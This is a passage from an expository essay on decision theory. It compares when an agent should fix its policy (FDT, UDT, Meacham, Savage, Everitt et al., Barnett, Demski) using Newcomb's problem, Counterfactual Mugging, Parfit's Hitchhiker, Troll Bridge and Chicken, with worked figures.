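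Refusing saves her $1,000 if the house is sound and makes no difference if it isn't. Her policy affects whether the psychologist writes to her, but not whether the house has termites.

FDT's main attraction is that the agent doesn't need to know where the systems that resemble her came from, whereas PCDT's advice to twins depends on their history. Friday's prediction and Monday's choice both depend on the output of the same function, and that output has no date, just as 7 times 8 did not become 56 on a particular day. Updateless decision theory, read in this logical way, applies the same idea to a whole policy, as in UDT1.1.

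However, a function has only one output for each input. If the agent's function returns "one box", then supposing that it returns "both boxes" is supposing something that could not have been true, like 7 × 8 being 54. Unless several acts tie for best, the agent supposes something impossible in this way whenever she considers an option other than the one she ends up choosing.

Barnett shows how serious this problem can be. Suppose an agent can take a $10 bill or a $5 bill, and her function returns "take the $10". If she supposes that it returns "take the $5", she contradicts a mathematical fact. In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so she can derive that taking the $5 would bring her a million dollars. FDT would then recommend the $5, although the example assumes that it recommends the $10.

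Yudkowsky and Soares consider this a technical problem rather than a philosophical one. People often reason sensibly about mathematical claims that may be false. A cryptographer can work out what would follow if a certain large number were prime, and her conclusions can be reasonable even if the number proves not to be prime, although a false mathematical claim logically implies every statement. Some researchers have tried to make such reasoning precise by giving probabilities to logical statements, including statements about what the agent's own function will return.

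Barnett grants that people may be able to identify the right consequences without a theory of how they do it. Philosophers have no agreed analysis of causation either, and he doesn't count that as a fatal flaw in CDT. But this comparison only partly defends FDT, because a causal theorist can often test whether an arrow belongs in a graph by changing one thing and watching another. Nobody can make a function return a different output, so the arrows that leave the output node rest on judgement. UDT1.1 has the same problem, because it relies on Dai's "mathematical intuition" to supply the consequences of each policy.

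Barnett's own solution depends on an ambiguity in the phrase "the agent's decision function". It can mean the particular function she uses, which could not have had a different output, or whichever function she uses, which could have been a different one. On the second reading, she can suppose that she uses a different function, which is false but not impossible. She then has to ask whether her twin would have used a different one too, and that depends on how the two came to be alike. So Barnett avoids the impossible suppositions, but his solution requires the agents' history, which FDT was meant to do without.

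### A starting point without evidence

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, works with suppositions that are possible but changes the beliefs from which the agent evaluates them. His comprehensive strategies, which assign an act to every decision problem, have a value that he calls cohesive expected utility:

CoEU(s) = Σ ic(w : s) × iu(w), summed over the possible worlds w.

Here *ic* stands for the agent's initial credences, or probabilities, and *iu* for her initial utilities. A causal theorist reads ic(w : s) as the probability that following strategy *s* would bring about world *w*, and an evidential theorist reads it as the probability of *w* given *s*. The agent finds the strategy with the highest value and performs the act it assigns to her present problem.

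This is the act she would have bound herself to at the start if she could have. She doesn't need to have made a plan or have unusual willpower, since her commitment is only hypothetical. An agent who first hears of the psychologist's prediction on Monday can still apply the formula.

Meacham discusses a betting case from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius in which the starting point makes a difference. The Yankees will play the Red Sox ten times and have a 90% chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees gains $1 if they win and loses $2 if they don't. A bet on the Red Sox gains $2 if they win and loses $1 if they don't. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it.

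Suppose he tells her that she will win. An ordinary EDT agent reasons that she will gain $1 by betting on the Yankees and $2 by betting on the Red Sox, so she chooses the Red Sox. If he tells her that she will lose, she again chooses the Red Sox, because she will then lose only $1. She therefore bets on the Red Sox every time, and her expected result over the series is

10 × (0.1 × $2 − 0.9 × $1) = −$7.

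Meacham's agent evaluates the strategies with the credences she had before the predictor told her anything. Always betting on the Yankees is worth 10 × (0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2) = $7, so she prefers it to always betting on the Red Sox and ignores the tips. In other cases, what she learns can still change her act, because her current credences are part of the problem her strategy responds to. But she does not use them to rank the strategies.

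Several people asked Meacham why an agent should do what seems reasonable by her initial credences instead of her current ones. He replies that if "reasonable" means maximising ordinary expected utility, the question assumes his theory is wrong. He thinks one should judge the theory by its recommendations. The reply is fair, but it makes the initial credences very important, since they determine the recommendations.

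Meacham admits that if the initial credences were just the first ones the agent ever had, choosing them would look arbitrary, and one might as well use her last. He prefers to interpret them as "ur-priors", the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence. Some philosophers think that only one set of ur-priors is rational, and others allow them to differ between agents. Meacham also mentions Dennis Whitcomb's suggestion that the agent's initial credences could be those of an ideal subject in her situation. Nobody has ever been without any evidence, so on the ur-prior reading, the starting point is not a moment in anyone's life.

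An agent may also be unsure what her initial credences were. For this case Meacham has a second formula, which uses her current utilities and averages over the possibilities:

CoEU₂(s) = Σ cr(icᵢ) × [Σ icᵢ(w : s) × u(w)], where the inner sum is over worlds w and the outer sum is over possible initial credences icᵢ.

If an agent is 75% confident in initial credences that make a strategy worth 10, and 25% confident in others that make it worth 2, the strategy's value is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8.

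Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, argues that removing evidence is the wrong remedy for Newcomb's problem. Greene wants a theory that recommends both one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the lesion case. The evidential reading of Meacham's colon fails in the lesion case, because not smoking is good news about the lesion from any starting point. That leaves the causal reading, but a one-boxing strategy can cause the predictor to put in the million only if the agent adopts it before the prediction.

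Suppose he makes it at noon on 1 July 2017. An agent without evidence doesn't know the date, so she has to ask how likely it is that noon on 1 July is still to come. Let *q* be that probability, let *x* be the probability that the million is there if the prediction is already past, and suppose that the predictor is practically perfect. The causal values are then

One-boxing: q × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × x × $1,000,000

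Two-boxing: q × $1,000 + (1 − q) × (x × $1,000,000 + $1,000)

One-boxing is better if *q* is above 0.001. If her ur-priors spread her position evenly over 10,000 days, then *q* is 0.002 when the prediction comes at the end of the twentieth day, and she should take one box, but *q* is 0.0005 when it comes at the end of the fifth, and she should take both. It is hard to see why the rational choice should depend on the day of the prediction. Greene also doubts that a person with no evidence would have definite probabilities about her place in time.

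Causal theorists think one-boxing is the best plan *before* the prediction, and an agent at that time can know a great deal, including the date. So the one-boxer needs to choose at an earlier time, and having less evidence does not put her there. Meacham could stipulate that the starting point comes before every prediction, but he would then be relying on its date. He could instead keep the evidential reading, which recommends one-boxing whatever the date, but he would then have to accept its advice about the lesion.

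Greene proposes comparing the effects of whole decision theories, starting from the point at which the agent could adopt one. If the predictor acted before the agent was born, a comparison that goes back to the prediction evaluates the rationality of whatever produced her, an "agent generator", rather than her own. This conflicts with Barnett's view, on which the policy node can be older than the agent. Greene suggests that FDT might avoid the problem of dates, since its agent doesn't have to place herself before or after the prediction, but she would have to reason from impossible suppositions.

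### The root of the decision tree

A decision tree shows an agent's possible acts and observations in the order they could occur. If she chooses a complete policy at the root, where the tree begins, her choice has a place in the model, and she can use the beliefs she has at that point.

The statistician Leonard Savage discussed this idea in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) using two proverbs. A person who follows "Look before you leap" considers everything that might happen and chooses a plan that covers it all, while a person who follows "You can cross that bridge when you come to it" leaves later decisions for later. Savage built his theory on the first proverb. In his theory an act is a function from states of the world to consequences, so choosing a single act may mean choosing what would ordinarily be called a long series of acts.

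The argument for this is that later choices often affect the value of earlier ones. In Savage's example, Jones can buy a sedan, buy a convertible or keep his money. What he gets from either car depends on later events and on what he does about them, so the options are not the three definite goods they appear to be. The convertible may be worth having only if he manages to arrange a long holiday somewhere warm, and he would regret buying either car if someone in his family fell ill and he needed the cash.

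Taken literally, the first proverb requires a person to choose a single policy for the rest of her life. Savage thought this ridiculous because it is far beyond human ability. No one could completely plan even a picnic or a game of chess. In practice, people apply the proverb within what he called a small world, a simplified description that leaves out most possibilities. He admitted he had no rule for choosing a good small world and suspected that the choice was a matter of judgement and experience.

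For ordinary problems, where the tree starts mainly affects how much effort planning takes. The umbrella calculation showed that an agent who plans everything at the root does as well as one who waits. The root matters much more in Newcomb's problem, where a causal decision theorist will plan to take one box if her tree starts on the Thursday before the prediction, but both boxes if it starts on Monday. The instruction to plan at the root doesn't specify which tree to draw, and if she first hears about the prediction on Monday, the Thursday tree describes a choice she never had.

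Game theorists have a similar dispute about a root that may never have existed. In a game of incomplete information, players lack some information about one another, such as what the others want or believe. The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1967 how to analyse such games by adding an opening move in which chance gives each player a "type", which comprises everything she knows privately, including her own tastes. Each player learns only her own type before she acts, and her strategy assigns an act to each type she might have. The stage before she learns her type is called the ex ante stage, and the stage after is called the interim stage.

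Analysing Harsanyi's players at either stage usually gives the same result. If each type has a positive probability and the other players' strategies stay the same, the best strategy ex ante is the one that assigns each type its best act, for the same reason as in the umbrella case. But the results can differ if types hold different opinions about the other players.

Suppose Clara wants to meet David, who will go to either the north café or the south café. She gets 3 if she goes to the same café, 0 if she goes to the other one, and 2 if she stays at home. She has two equally likely types, and David's choice doesn't depend on which type she is. One type is 90% confident that he will go north, and the other is 90% confident that he will go south. Each type expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from going to the café she favours, more than the 2 she would get at home.

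At the ex ante stage, Clara does not yet have either hunch. Her strategy is to go north if she turns out to be the first type and south if she turns out to be the second. Wherever David goes, this gives her an even chance of finding him, so the strategy is worth 1.5, while staying at home is worth 2. If she had really chosen at that stage, she would have rejected the strategy, even though it seems right to both of her types.

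This is a criticism of Clara only if there was such a stage. If she drew her hunch from a hat this morning, there was one. If she has always been the sort of person who expects David to go north, the other type is only someone David thinks he might be dealing with. In that case, no actual person ever faced both possibilities, so nobody made the mistake of choosing a strategy worth 1.5.

The economist Faruk Gul raised this kind of objection against Robert Aumann in 1998. Aumann's work assumes that players start from a common prior, a single set of probabilities they all share before they receive their different information. Gul questioned what a common prior could mean if there had been no earlier stage. Game theorists can answer part of the objection by describing it in terms of present beliefs. In games with finitely many possibilities, a common prior exists exactly when the players could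 not all agree to a bet that they all knew each of them expected to win. This makes the assumption meaningful, but it doesn't identify a moment when anyone chose a strategy. Reinhard Selten had earlier suggested to Harsanyi that each type could be treated as a separate player who chooses only her own act. The strategy is then a list of several players' choices, and no single person chooses all of it.

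### Again at every step

According to Richard Bellman's principle of optimality, whatever an agent's first act is and whatever results from it, the rest of a best policy must be a best policy for the situation she has reached. If this holds, she can choose a policy for the remaining future at each step, without losing anything by not settling her whole life at the root. Choosing at each step also fits the usual view of when decisions happen. Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, describes standard decision theory as requiring agents to privilege the perspective of the present.

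Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, apply this approach to an agent who is part of the world she acts in. Some hidden fact, such as a predictor's forecast or an infection, may influence both what she does and what she observes. She alternates between acting and observing for a fixed number of steps, and each observation brings a payoff. Let *h* be the history so far, *a* her next act and *e* the observation that follows. The value of acting and then keeping to her policy is

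V(h, a) = Σ p(e) × [u(e) + V(h, a, e)], summed over the possible observations e,

where u(e) is the payoff and V(h, a, e) is the value of continuing from there. The agent works backwards from her last step. Her policy is time consistent if, after every possible history, the act it assigns has the highest value.

The formula leaves open how to calculate p(e), and Everitt and colleagues consider three ways:

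| Theory | What p(e) is |
|---|---|
| Action-evidential | The probability of *e* given the history and the next act |
| Policy-evidential | The probability of *e* given the history, the next act and all the later acts in her policy |
| Causal | The probability of *e* given the history, with the next act set by intervention |

EDT therefore splits into two theories. An action-evidential agent treats only her next act as evidence about the hidden fact, while a policy-evidential agent also treats her future acts as evidence.

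Everitt and colleagues prove that CDT does not split in this way. p(e) is the same whether the agent intervenes only on her next act or on all her later acts as well. The later acts come after *e*, so they can't cause it, and because she sets them by intervention, they are no evidence about the hidden fact either. This is consistent with Barnett's view that intervening on a policy differs from intervening on an act, because his policy node comes before the prediction and has an arrow to it. In the model of Everitt and colleagues, a policy is only a series of acts that the agent has yet to perform.

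In one of their examples, the agent faces Newcomb's problem but may first look inside the opaque box. The predictor is right 99% of the time, and before she does anything, the box is equally likely to be full or empty. Looking is free, and the decision to look is no evidence about the contents. These are the values of her six policies:

| Policy | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
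| Look, then take one box | $500,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Look, then take both | $501,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |
| Don't look, take one box | $990,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Don't look, take both | $11,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |
| Look, take one box only if it is empty | $500,500 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| Look, take one box only if it is full | $500,500 | $500,500 | $500,500 |

The first row shows how the two evidential theories differ. When an action-evidential agent considers looking, she gives the million a probability of 0.5, since looking is no evidence either way. Once she has seen what is in the box, her later choice gives her no more evidence about it. So the plan to look and then take one box is worth $500,000. A policy-evidential agent counts her later one-boxing as evidence from the start. Given that she will take one box whatever she sees, the box is full with probability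 0.99, so the plan is worth $990,000.

She can't carry out that plan, though. Once she has looked and found the box full, taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000 and taking one is worth $1,000,000. If she finds it empty, taking both is worth $1,000 and taking one is worth nothing. She would take both boxes in either case, so the plan isn't time consistent. Under both evidential theories, she should therefore take one box without looking. The causal agent takes both boxes whether she looks or not, so she doesn't mind looking.

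The evidential agents agree about what to do but disagree about how bad it would be to look. Both would take both boxes if they looked. An action-evidential agent values looking at $501,000, so she would pay up to $489,000 to keep the box closed. A policy-evidential agent values it at $11,000 and would pay up to $979,000. If keeping the box closed cost $600,000, only the policy-evidential agent would pay.

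It is strange that an agent would pay so much to avoid free information about a box whose contents can't change. Everitt and colleagues judge decision theories by how much utility the agent ends up with, and by that standard the best agent doesn't mind looking in the box and takes only one box whatever it sees. None of their three theories can produce such an agent, because each has the agent choose again at every step, starting from what it has just seen.

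Requiring time consistency also prevents some absurd results. Without it, a policy-evidential agent might try to make rain less likely by planning to do something very out of character if it rained, since rain would look improbable given that plan. But if it did rain, she would have no reason to do the strange thing, so the plan is not time-consistent.

Another example from Everitt and colleagues is meant to show that the two evidential theories can recommend different acts. Half of all agents have a parasite that makes people fond of cats. Seeing a doctor removes the parasite but has a utility of −4, being sick has a utility of −10, and petting a kitten has a utility of 1. Among agents who skip the doctor, the healthy ones always meet a kitten, and 20% of them pet it. The infected ones meet a kitten only one time in five, and 80% of those pet it. Both evidential agents plan not to pet a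 kitten, because the evidence of infection would outweigh the pleasure. The action-evidential value of skipping the doctor is then about −4.3, so the action-evidential agent goes. The policy-evidential value is about −3.5, so the policy-evidential agent stays away, because she counts her plan not to pet a kitten as evidence that she is healthy.

This result depends on the model requiring every agent to make a second choice, even if she has fallen sick without meeting a kitten. In that case the choice has no effect, and the model gives each option a probability of one half. Conditioning on a policy that specifies one of the options therefore removes half of the histories in which she is sick and has met no kitten, which makes her look healthier than she is. If the model omits the choice in that case, the policy-evidential value of skipping the doctor is about −5.1, and she goes to the doctor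 too.

The reason is that the formula conditions on the agent's acts agreeing with her policy, not on her having it. An infected agent who never meets a kitten has not petted one, whatever she would have done if she had met one. If 80% of infected agents and 20% of healthy agents were *disposed* to pet kittens, then being disposed not to would lower her probability of infection to 0.2. Skipping the doctor would be worth −2, and her reasoning would be sound by evidential standards. But her disposition would then need its own node in the graph, as in Barnett's theory, and she would have to decide when it began.

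The causal version has a different weakness. Its advice depends on what the modeller counts as a hidden fact. In the usual model of Newcomb's problem, the contents of the box are hidden and already settled, and the causal agent takes both boxes. A modeller could instead treat the contents as a chance result that follows her act, with the box full 99% of the time if she takes one box and 1% of the time if she takes both. Everything she could observe would have the same probability as before, and the evidential theories would give the same advice, but the causal agent would now take one box. Most people would say the second model gets the causal order wrong, because the predictor filled the box before she acted. But Everitt and colleagues note that nobody has a general rule for deciding which uncertainties to treat as hidden facts.

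The table shows what the agent holds fixed under each answer and what she does in the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, where the box is closed.

| When she chooses the policy | What she holds fixed while comparing policies | Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|
| At no time (FDT) | Whatever doesn't depend on the output of her decision function, such as termites or a lesion | One box |
| At a point without evidence (Meacham, causal reading) | Her initial credences about how the world works and where she is in time | One box if the prediction is likely enough to lie ahead |
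| At the root of the tree (Savage, with CDT) | Everything before the root | One box if the tree starts before the prediction, otherwise both |
| At every step, action-evidential | The history so far, but not her beliefs about hidden facts, which change with her next act | One box |
| At every step, policy-evidential | The history so far, but not her beliefs about hidden facts, which change with all her remaining acts | One box |
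| At every step, causal | The history so far and her beliefs about hidden facts | Both boxes |

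## Which observations count when a policy is judged

By the time an agent acts, she has usually learned things that nobody knew at the date of her policy. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem she checks her bank balance on Monday, before she answers the psychologist, and finds the $1,000,000 there. If she counts this evidence when comparing her policies, she should accept his $1,000 as well, just as an agent who has looked inside the opaque box would take both boxes. Barnett would then gain nothing by intervening on the policy instead of the act. So he needs a rule about which evidence the agent sets aside, and his rule depends on the date of the policy.

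### The interval between policy and act

Barnett calls the time between the policy node and the act the "pre-act post-policy" time. He says an agent should not condition on what happens in this interval when she calculates the expected utilities of her policies. She should give each event in it the probability from her causal graph, even if she knows how it turned out. Her observations still affect what she does, because once she has found the best policy, she looks up the act it assigns to what she has observed.

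The rule matters in the bank balance problem, though not in the umbrella problem. If the agent can only choose between refusing the bill whatever her balance and accepting it whatever her balance, refusing is still a much better policy, so she should refuse the $1,000 even though she can see that the million is already in her account.

### The Curious Benefactor

The rule is harder to accept when a coin toss is involved, as in a problem that Barnett calls the Curious Benefactor. A wealthy psychologist tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $5. If it lands heads, he gives her $1,000,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid on tails. The coin lands tails, and he explains the game and asks her for the $5.

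The problem comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), where an honest predictor named Omega asks for $100 and the prize is $10,000. With Barnett's figures and a perfect predictor, the two policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Value without conditioning | Value given tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails | $1,000,000 | −$5 | $499,997.50 | −$5 |
| Refuse on tails | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

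Causal and evidential decision theorists both tell the agent to refuse. They condition on everything she has observed, including how the coin landed, so they compare losing $5 with losing nothing. Barnett dates her policy to before the toss, so his agent gives heads and tails a probability of 0.5 each. She calculates that paying is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $5 = $499,997.50, and she pays the $5 even though she knows that the coin landed tails and that she will get nothing in return.

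### Tossing the coin earlier

The essay *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* asks where the 0.5 in this calculation comes from, and points to the time before the toss, when the coin could still have landed either way. For Barnett, it also matters whether the agent's policy existed by then. He doesn't discuss an earlier toss, but we can work out what his rule implies for one.

Suppose a programmer finishes an artificial agent's source code on 1 March, so the agent's policy dates from that day. The psychologist tosses his coin on 2 March, and in April he tells her that it landed tails and asks for $5. The toss falls between the policy and the act, so she ignores the result and pays. Now suppose the psychologist tossed the coin on 28 February and the programmer recorded the result in the agent's code. Neither the toss nor her learning of it falls in that interval, so she conditions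 on tails. Paying is then worth −$5, and she should refuse. The odds, the prize and what she knows in April are the same in both cases.

The rule is less clear if she first hears in April about a toss from February. Barnett states it for variables located in the interval, which excludes the toss. But he also says his theory does not condition on observations that an agent makes "in its lifetime", and she hears about the toss during hers. She should refuse on the first reading and pay on the second.

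It is hard to see why two days should matter so much. An updateless agent with a prior from before either toss would pay in both cases, and a causal decision theorist would refuse in both. Barnett's rule may not give a definite answer for a human, whose policy may have no definite date.

### Parfit's Hitchhiker

Barnett admits that he has no compelling argument for paying in the Curious Benefactor. He instead argues for his rule from a case that Derek Parfit described in 1984. An agent's car breaks down in the desert at midnight, and the only other driver nearby stops. She offers the driver a large reward for taking her home, but she can pay it only once she gets there. She cannot lie convincingly, so he can tell whether she will keep her promise.

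Barnett gives no figures, so let the rescue be worth $1,000,000 to her and the reward be $1,000.

| Policy | Value judged from the desert | Value once she is home |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the reward | $999,000 | $999,000 |
| Keep the money | $0, because the driver leaves her there | $1,000,000 |

An agent who conditions on being home will keep the money. The driver can see this in her face, so he leaves her in the desert. Barnett's agent treats her arrival as an event in the interval, so she compares the policies as if she could still die in the desert. The driver foresees that she will pay and rescues her, and she then pays without needing any special power to bind herself in advance.

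Barnett concludes that ignoring such observations is an advantage. A causal decision theorist may ask why being rational should include being able to give credible assurances. Barnett replies that giving the assurance and keeping it makes the agent's life go as well as it can. This seems reasonable in the desert case, where everyone whose policy is to pay ends up alive and $1,000 poorer, and everyone whose policy is not to pay is left behind.

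The argument doesn't apply to the coin toss. The agent who pays the psychologist on tails is $5 poorer than if she had been the kind of agent who refuses, and nothing in her life makes up for the loss. Her policy also helps cause her to get home in the hitchhiker case, but it has no effect on how the coin lands. She could follow a narrower rule and set aside only those events that her policy helps to cause. She would then pay the driver and refuse the $1,000 bill after seeing her bank balance, but she would condition on tails and keep her $5. It also wouldn't matter whether the psychologist tossed the coin in February or March. The hitchhiker case supports this narrower rule as well as it supports Barnett's.

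A symmetrical version of the game gives Barnett a better argument. Suppose the psychologist asks for $5 however the coin lands, and pays out $1,000,000 if he predicts that the agent would have paid on the other result. An agent who pays on both results gets $999,995 for certain. If the coin lands heads, an agent who follows the narrower rule conditions on heads and reasons that the prize now depends only on what she would have done on tails. Paying would only lose her $5, so she refuses. She would refuse on tails for the same reason, so she gets nothing either way. An agent therefore does better here if she ignores an event that her policy did not cause. But everyone who pays in this version makes money, which is not true of the original. Someone can therefore accept this conclusion and still refuse to pay when only heads offers a prize.

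### Ignoring what one knows

The most obvious objection to paying is that the agent bases her decision on a possibility she knows to be unreal. Barnett considers this the biggest problem for his theory. He points out that the agent responds to her observation, since she pays only because the coin landed tails. But he concedes that this doesn't answer the objection, because the unreal possibility still determines what she does. He accepts this consequence and relies on the hitchhiker case to make it more tolerable.

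It also seems that a swindler could exploit her by tossing his coin until it landed tails, approaching her only then, and collecting $5 without risking the million. Barnett replies that this is a different decision problem. If no result would have brought her the prize, the policy of paying is worth −$5, so on his theory she should refuse.

The reply is correct if she knows which game she is in. Suppose instead that she gives probability *h* to the psychologist's being honest and 1 − *h* to his being a swindler. Paying is then worth

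h × $499,997.50 − (1 − h) × $5,

which is positive whenever *h* is above about 1 in 100,000. A swindler only has to leave her with a sliver of doubt. With Nesov's stakes she would pay if *h* were above about 2%. The agent is vulnerable because the promised prize is so large compared with the payment, and swindlers can promise as much as they like.

Barnett's rule also makes it difficult to explain how she could find out that she faces a swindler. Suppose she watches him toss the coin five times and put it away only when it lands tails. She observes this after the date of her policy, so the rule, taken literally, requires her to ignore it. But Barnett's reply requires her to use it, because it is how she knows about the swindle. He seems to need a distinction between evidence about which game she is playing, which she may use to draw her causal graph, and evidence about how a chance event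 within the game turned out, which she must ignore. He doesn't say how to make this distinction, and her situation could also be described as the game in which the coin has landed tails and the psychologist wants $5. The result of the toss would then be part of the description of the game.

### When the prior is wrong

Updateless theories have a similar problem, as Abram Demski argues in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024). When decision theorists apply UDT to a puzzle, they treat the probabilities in the puzzle's description as the agent's prior. But a real agent has to learn from experience that it faces a fair coin and an honest predictor. To learn this, it must start with a broad prior, which gives some probability to a great many possible worlds, some of them bizarre.

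Demski's example is Lizard World, where lizards reward agents for having a policy of updating on their observations. Suppose an agent's prior assigns probability 0.5 to being on Earth, where it will face Nesov's problem, and 0.5 to being in Lizard World, where it will receive $20,000 if its policy is to refuse Omega on Earth. On Earth, the policy of paying Omega is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. Before the agent knows which world it is in, the policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $4,950 = $2,475, and the policy of refusing is worth 0.5 × $20,000 = $10,000.

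An updateless agent with this prior refuses to pay Omega, even after a lifetime on Earth without seeing a lizard. If the probability of Lizard World is lowered to 1%, a reward there of just over $490,000 still leads the agent to refuse. So the usual claim that UDT recommends paying Omega assumes that nothing else in the prior outweighs the prize. Demski considers that assumption implausible for an agent with a broad prior.

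In the essay's dialogue, a critic answers that an agent can only trust its own prior, because that is the most accurate description of the world it can give. If the prior implies that lizards matter, the agent has a good reason to take them into account. Demski replies by imagining designers who want an artificial agent to use humanity's prior but have only narrowed it down to two candidates, one of which would lead to catastrophe by human standards. Even the critic wants the agent to find out which candidate is right and drop the other, rather than weigh them equally forever. Demski thinks people are in the same position, because they are still working out which prior they ought to endorse. If so, an agent can have a reason to change its prior, though the example doesn't show when or by how much.

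### Letting an early stage of reasoning choose

So far the agent has learned by observing, but she can also learn by calculating. Omega could replace the coin with a distant digit of π and ask for $100 if the digit is odd. Before she works out the digit, odd and even seem equally likely to her, and paying looks like a good policy. If she finds that it is odd, she knows it could not have been even. A digit of π has no date, so it is neither inside nor outside Barnett's interval, but there is still a point in her reasoning before she knows it.

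*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski 2017) uses this point in place of a date. The proposal relies on a logical inductor, a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. Suppose the agent will run its inductor for *n* stages before it acts. At a much earlier stage, *f(n)*, it pauses and uses the probabilities it has then to choose a policy. A policy here is a program that takes the probabilities from stage *n* as input and returns an act. What the agent learns after the pause can therefore affect its act, but only in the way the chosen policy specifies.

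The advice depends on how early the pause comes. Suppose *n* is 1,000,000 and the agent needs 500 stages to work out the digit.

| How the agent sets its pause | Stage at which it chooses the policy | Does it know the digit? | Value of paying if the digit is odd | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of *n* (base 2) | About 20 | No | $4,950 | Pays |
| Square root of *n* | 1,000 | Yes | −$100 | Refuses |

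If the agent paused earlier, it would pay even in cases where the digits are easier to compute. However, the inductor's early probabilities are poor, and an agent that relies on them has to take crazier possibilities seriously. It also takes longer to arrive at sensible policies in general. Demski considers this a real trade-off and notes that the method gives no guidance on how to make it. He calls policy selection "a dirty trick" that solves several problems at once without explaining them.

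One of those problems is a version of Newcomb's in which the predictor runs the inductor for *g(n)* stages, fewer than the agent's *n*, and fills the opaque box if it expects the agent to take only that box. The agent has time to reproduce the predictor's whole calculation, so it can know what the box contains when it acts. If it chooses its policy at that point, it takes both boxes, and a predictor that has learned this leaves the opaque box empty. If it chooses well before stage *g(n)*, the predictor can follow the calculation that selects the policy and respond to the result, so the best policy is to take one box.

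In another case, an agent even has to set aside the fact that it exists. Its creator examines its code and will run it only if it would plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never existing. Once it knows that it is running, it has no reason to plant any. It will plant them if it chooses its policy before it has inferred that it exists. If its designers build in that knowledge from the start, for example through its sensory data, it has no earlier stage at which to choose.

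Richard Ngo suggested in a comment on Demski's essay that the agent could use an even earlier stage to decide how to use the early stage. Martín Soto replied that this adds protection against learning too much too soon, but gives more power to a very early stage that makes sillier decisions. He thinks there is no general solution, because an agent would already have to know which information it should use. According to Demski, an agent that ignores too much information may hand control to beings that don't exist, while one that ignores too little may miss chances to cooperate with others who reason as it does.

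In a problem called Troll Bridge, choosing a different stage may not help. An agent can stay on its side of a bridge, for a payoff of 5, or cross, for a payoff of 10. The agent occasionally experiments at random in order to learn, and a troll blows up the bridge, for a payoff of 0, exactly when the agent crosses as an experiment. Crossing deliberately is therefore safe. But suppose the agent could prove that crossing leads to 0. It would then never cross deliberately, so if it did cross, it would be experimenting, and the troll would blow up the bridge. The agent can therefore show that if it is provable that crossing leads to 0, then crossing does lead to 0. By a result in logic called Löb's theorem, an agent that can show this can also prove that crossing leads to 0, so it stays off the bridge. Demski argues that any *f(n)* that keeps growing will eventually reach this proof. He had not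 checked the argument in detail, and Paul Christiano doubted it in another comment.

### Revising the prior when new possibilities come up

A prior can also go wrong by leaving out a possibility the agent has never thought of. If she thinks of it later, ordinary conditioning doesn't tell her what probability to give it. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, propose that she revise her prior in such cases but still judge her policies from the starting point. They worry that early artificial agents might rush into commitments before thinking of everything relevant.

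The example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. Alice is one driver. The other moves first, and normally he predicts her policy perfectly. He swerves if he expects her to dare whatever he does, and he dares if he expects her to swerve when he dares. But he may be crazy, in which case he dares whatever her policy is. Alice will dare if he swerves, so her policies differ only in what she does if he dares. Let *c* be her prior probability that he is crazy.

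| Alice's act if he dares | Her payoff with a normal driver | Her payoff with a crazy driver | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | 0, because he swerves | −10, because they crash | −10c |
| Swerve | −1 | −1 | −1 |

She should swerve if *c* is above 1/10. Now suppose that she has never thought of crazy drivers. She plans to dare because she expects him to swerve. Crazy drivers occur to her only after he dares.

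A closed-minded agent keeps to her plan as if she had not had the thought, and crashes. An open-minded agent asks what probability she should have given to crazy drivers at the start. If her answer is 1/2, daring is worth −5, so she swerves. If it is 1/20, daring is worth −0.5 and she still dares, even though the driver in front of her must be crazy, because a normal driver who had predicted this would have swerved. Unlike an agent who conditions, she doesn't use the sight of the other driver daring as evidence about which kind of driver she has met, though it can bring a new possibility to mind.

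Other players can exploit an open-minded agent. A normal driver who knows that Alice would settle on 1/2 can dare on purpose, so that she thinks of crazy drivers and swerves. She then gets −1, whereas a closed-minded agent would have got 0 against the same driver. Macé and colleagues define a second version of the theory, in which the agent keeps her old policies whenever revising them would let others exploit her in this way. They show that no agent can always both avoid such exploitation and follow the policy that is best by her revised prior. They prefer the exploitable version, because under the other one Alice risks a crash that she now considers far too likely.

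Neither version settles whether Alice should choose 1/2 or 1/20. Reverse Bayesianism, a popular principle, holds that when she thinks of a new possibility, the relative probabilities of those she already had in mind should stay the same. This leaves the probability of the new one open, and critics object that discovering it can itself be a reason to reconsider the relative probabilities of the old ones. Schipper (2025) shows that an agent who lacks even a little confidence in her prior may drop it altogether when she becomes aware of something new. Statisticians have met a related difficulty with open-minded Bayesianism, a method of adding hypotheses during an inquiry, which gave Macé and colleagues their term. Sterkenburg and de Heide's *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* shows that the original form of the method loses the classical guarantee that an agent's probabilities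 will eventually agree with those of the true hypothesis, though a forward-looking form keeps a version of it.

Demski wants an agent to be able to revise its prior even if it has thought of every possibility. Suppose Omega comes back every week about the same coin toss. If the coin landed tails, he asks for $100 each time, and if it had landed heads, he would have paid $10,000 for each week in which the agent would have paid on tails. The calculation is the same every week, so an updateless agent keeps paying forever. After a hundred weeks it has lost $10,000 for the sake of heads, which never came up, and Demski expects many people who would have paid at first to feel foolish by then.

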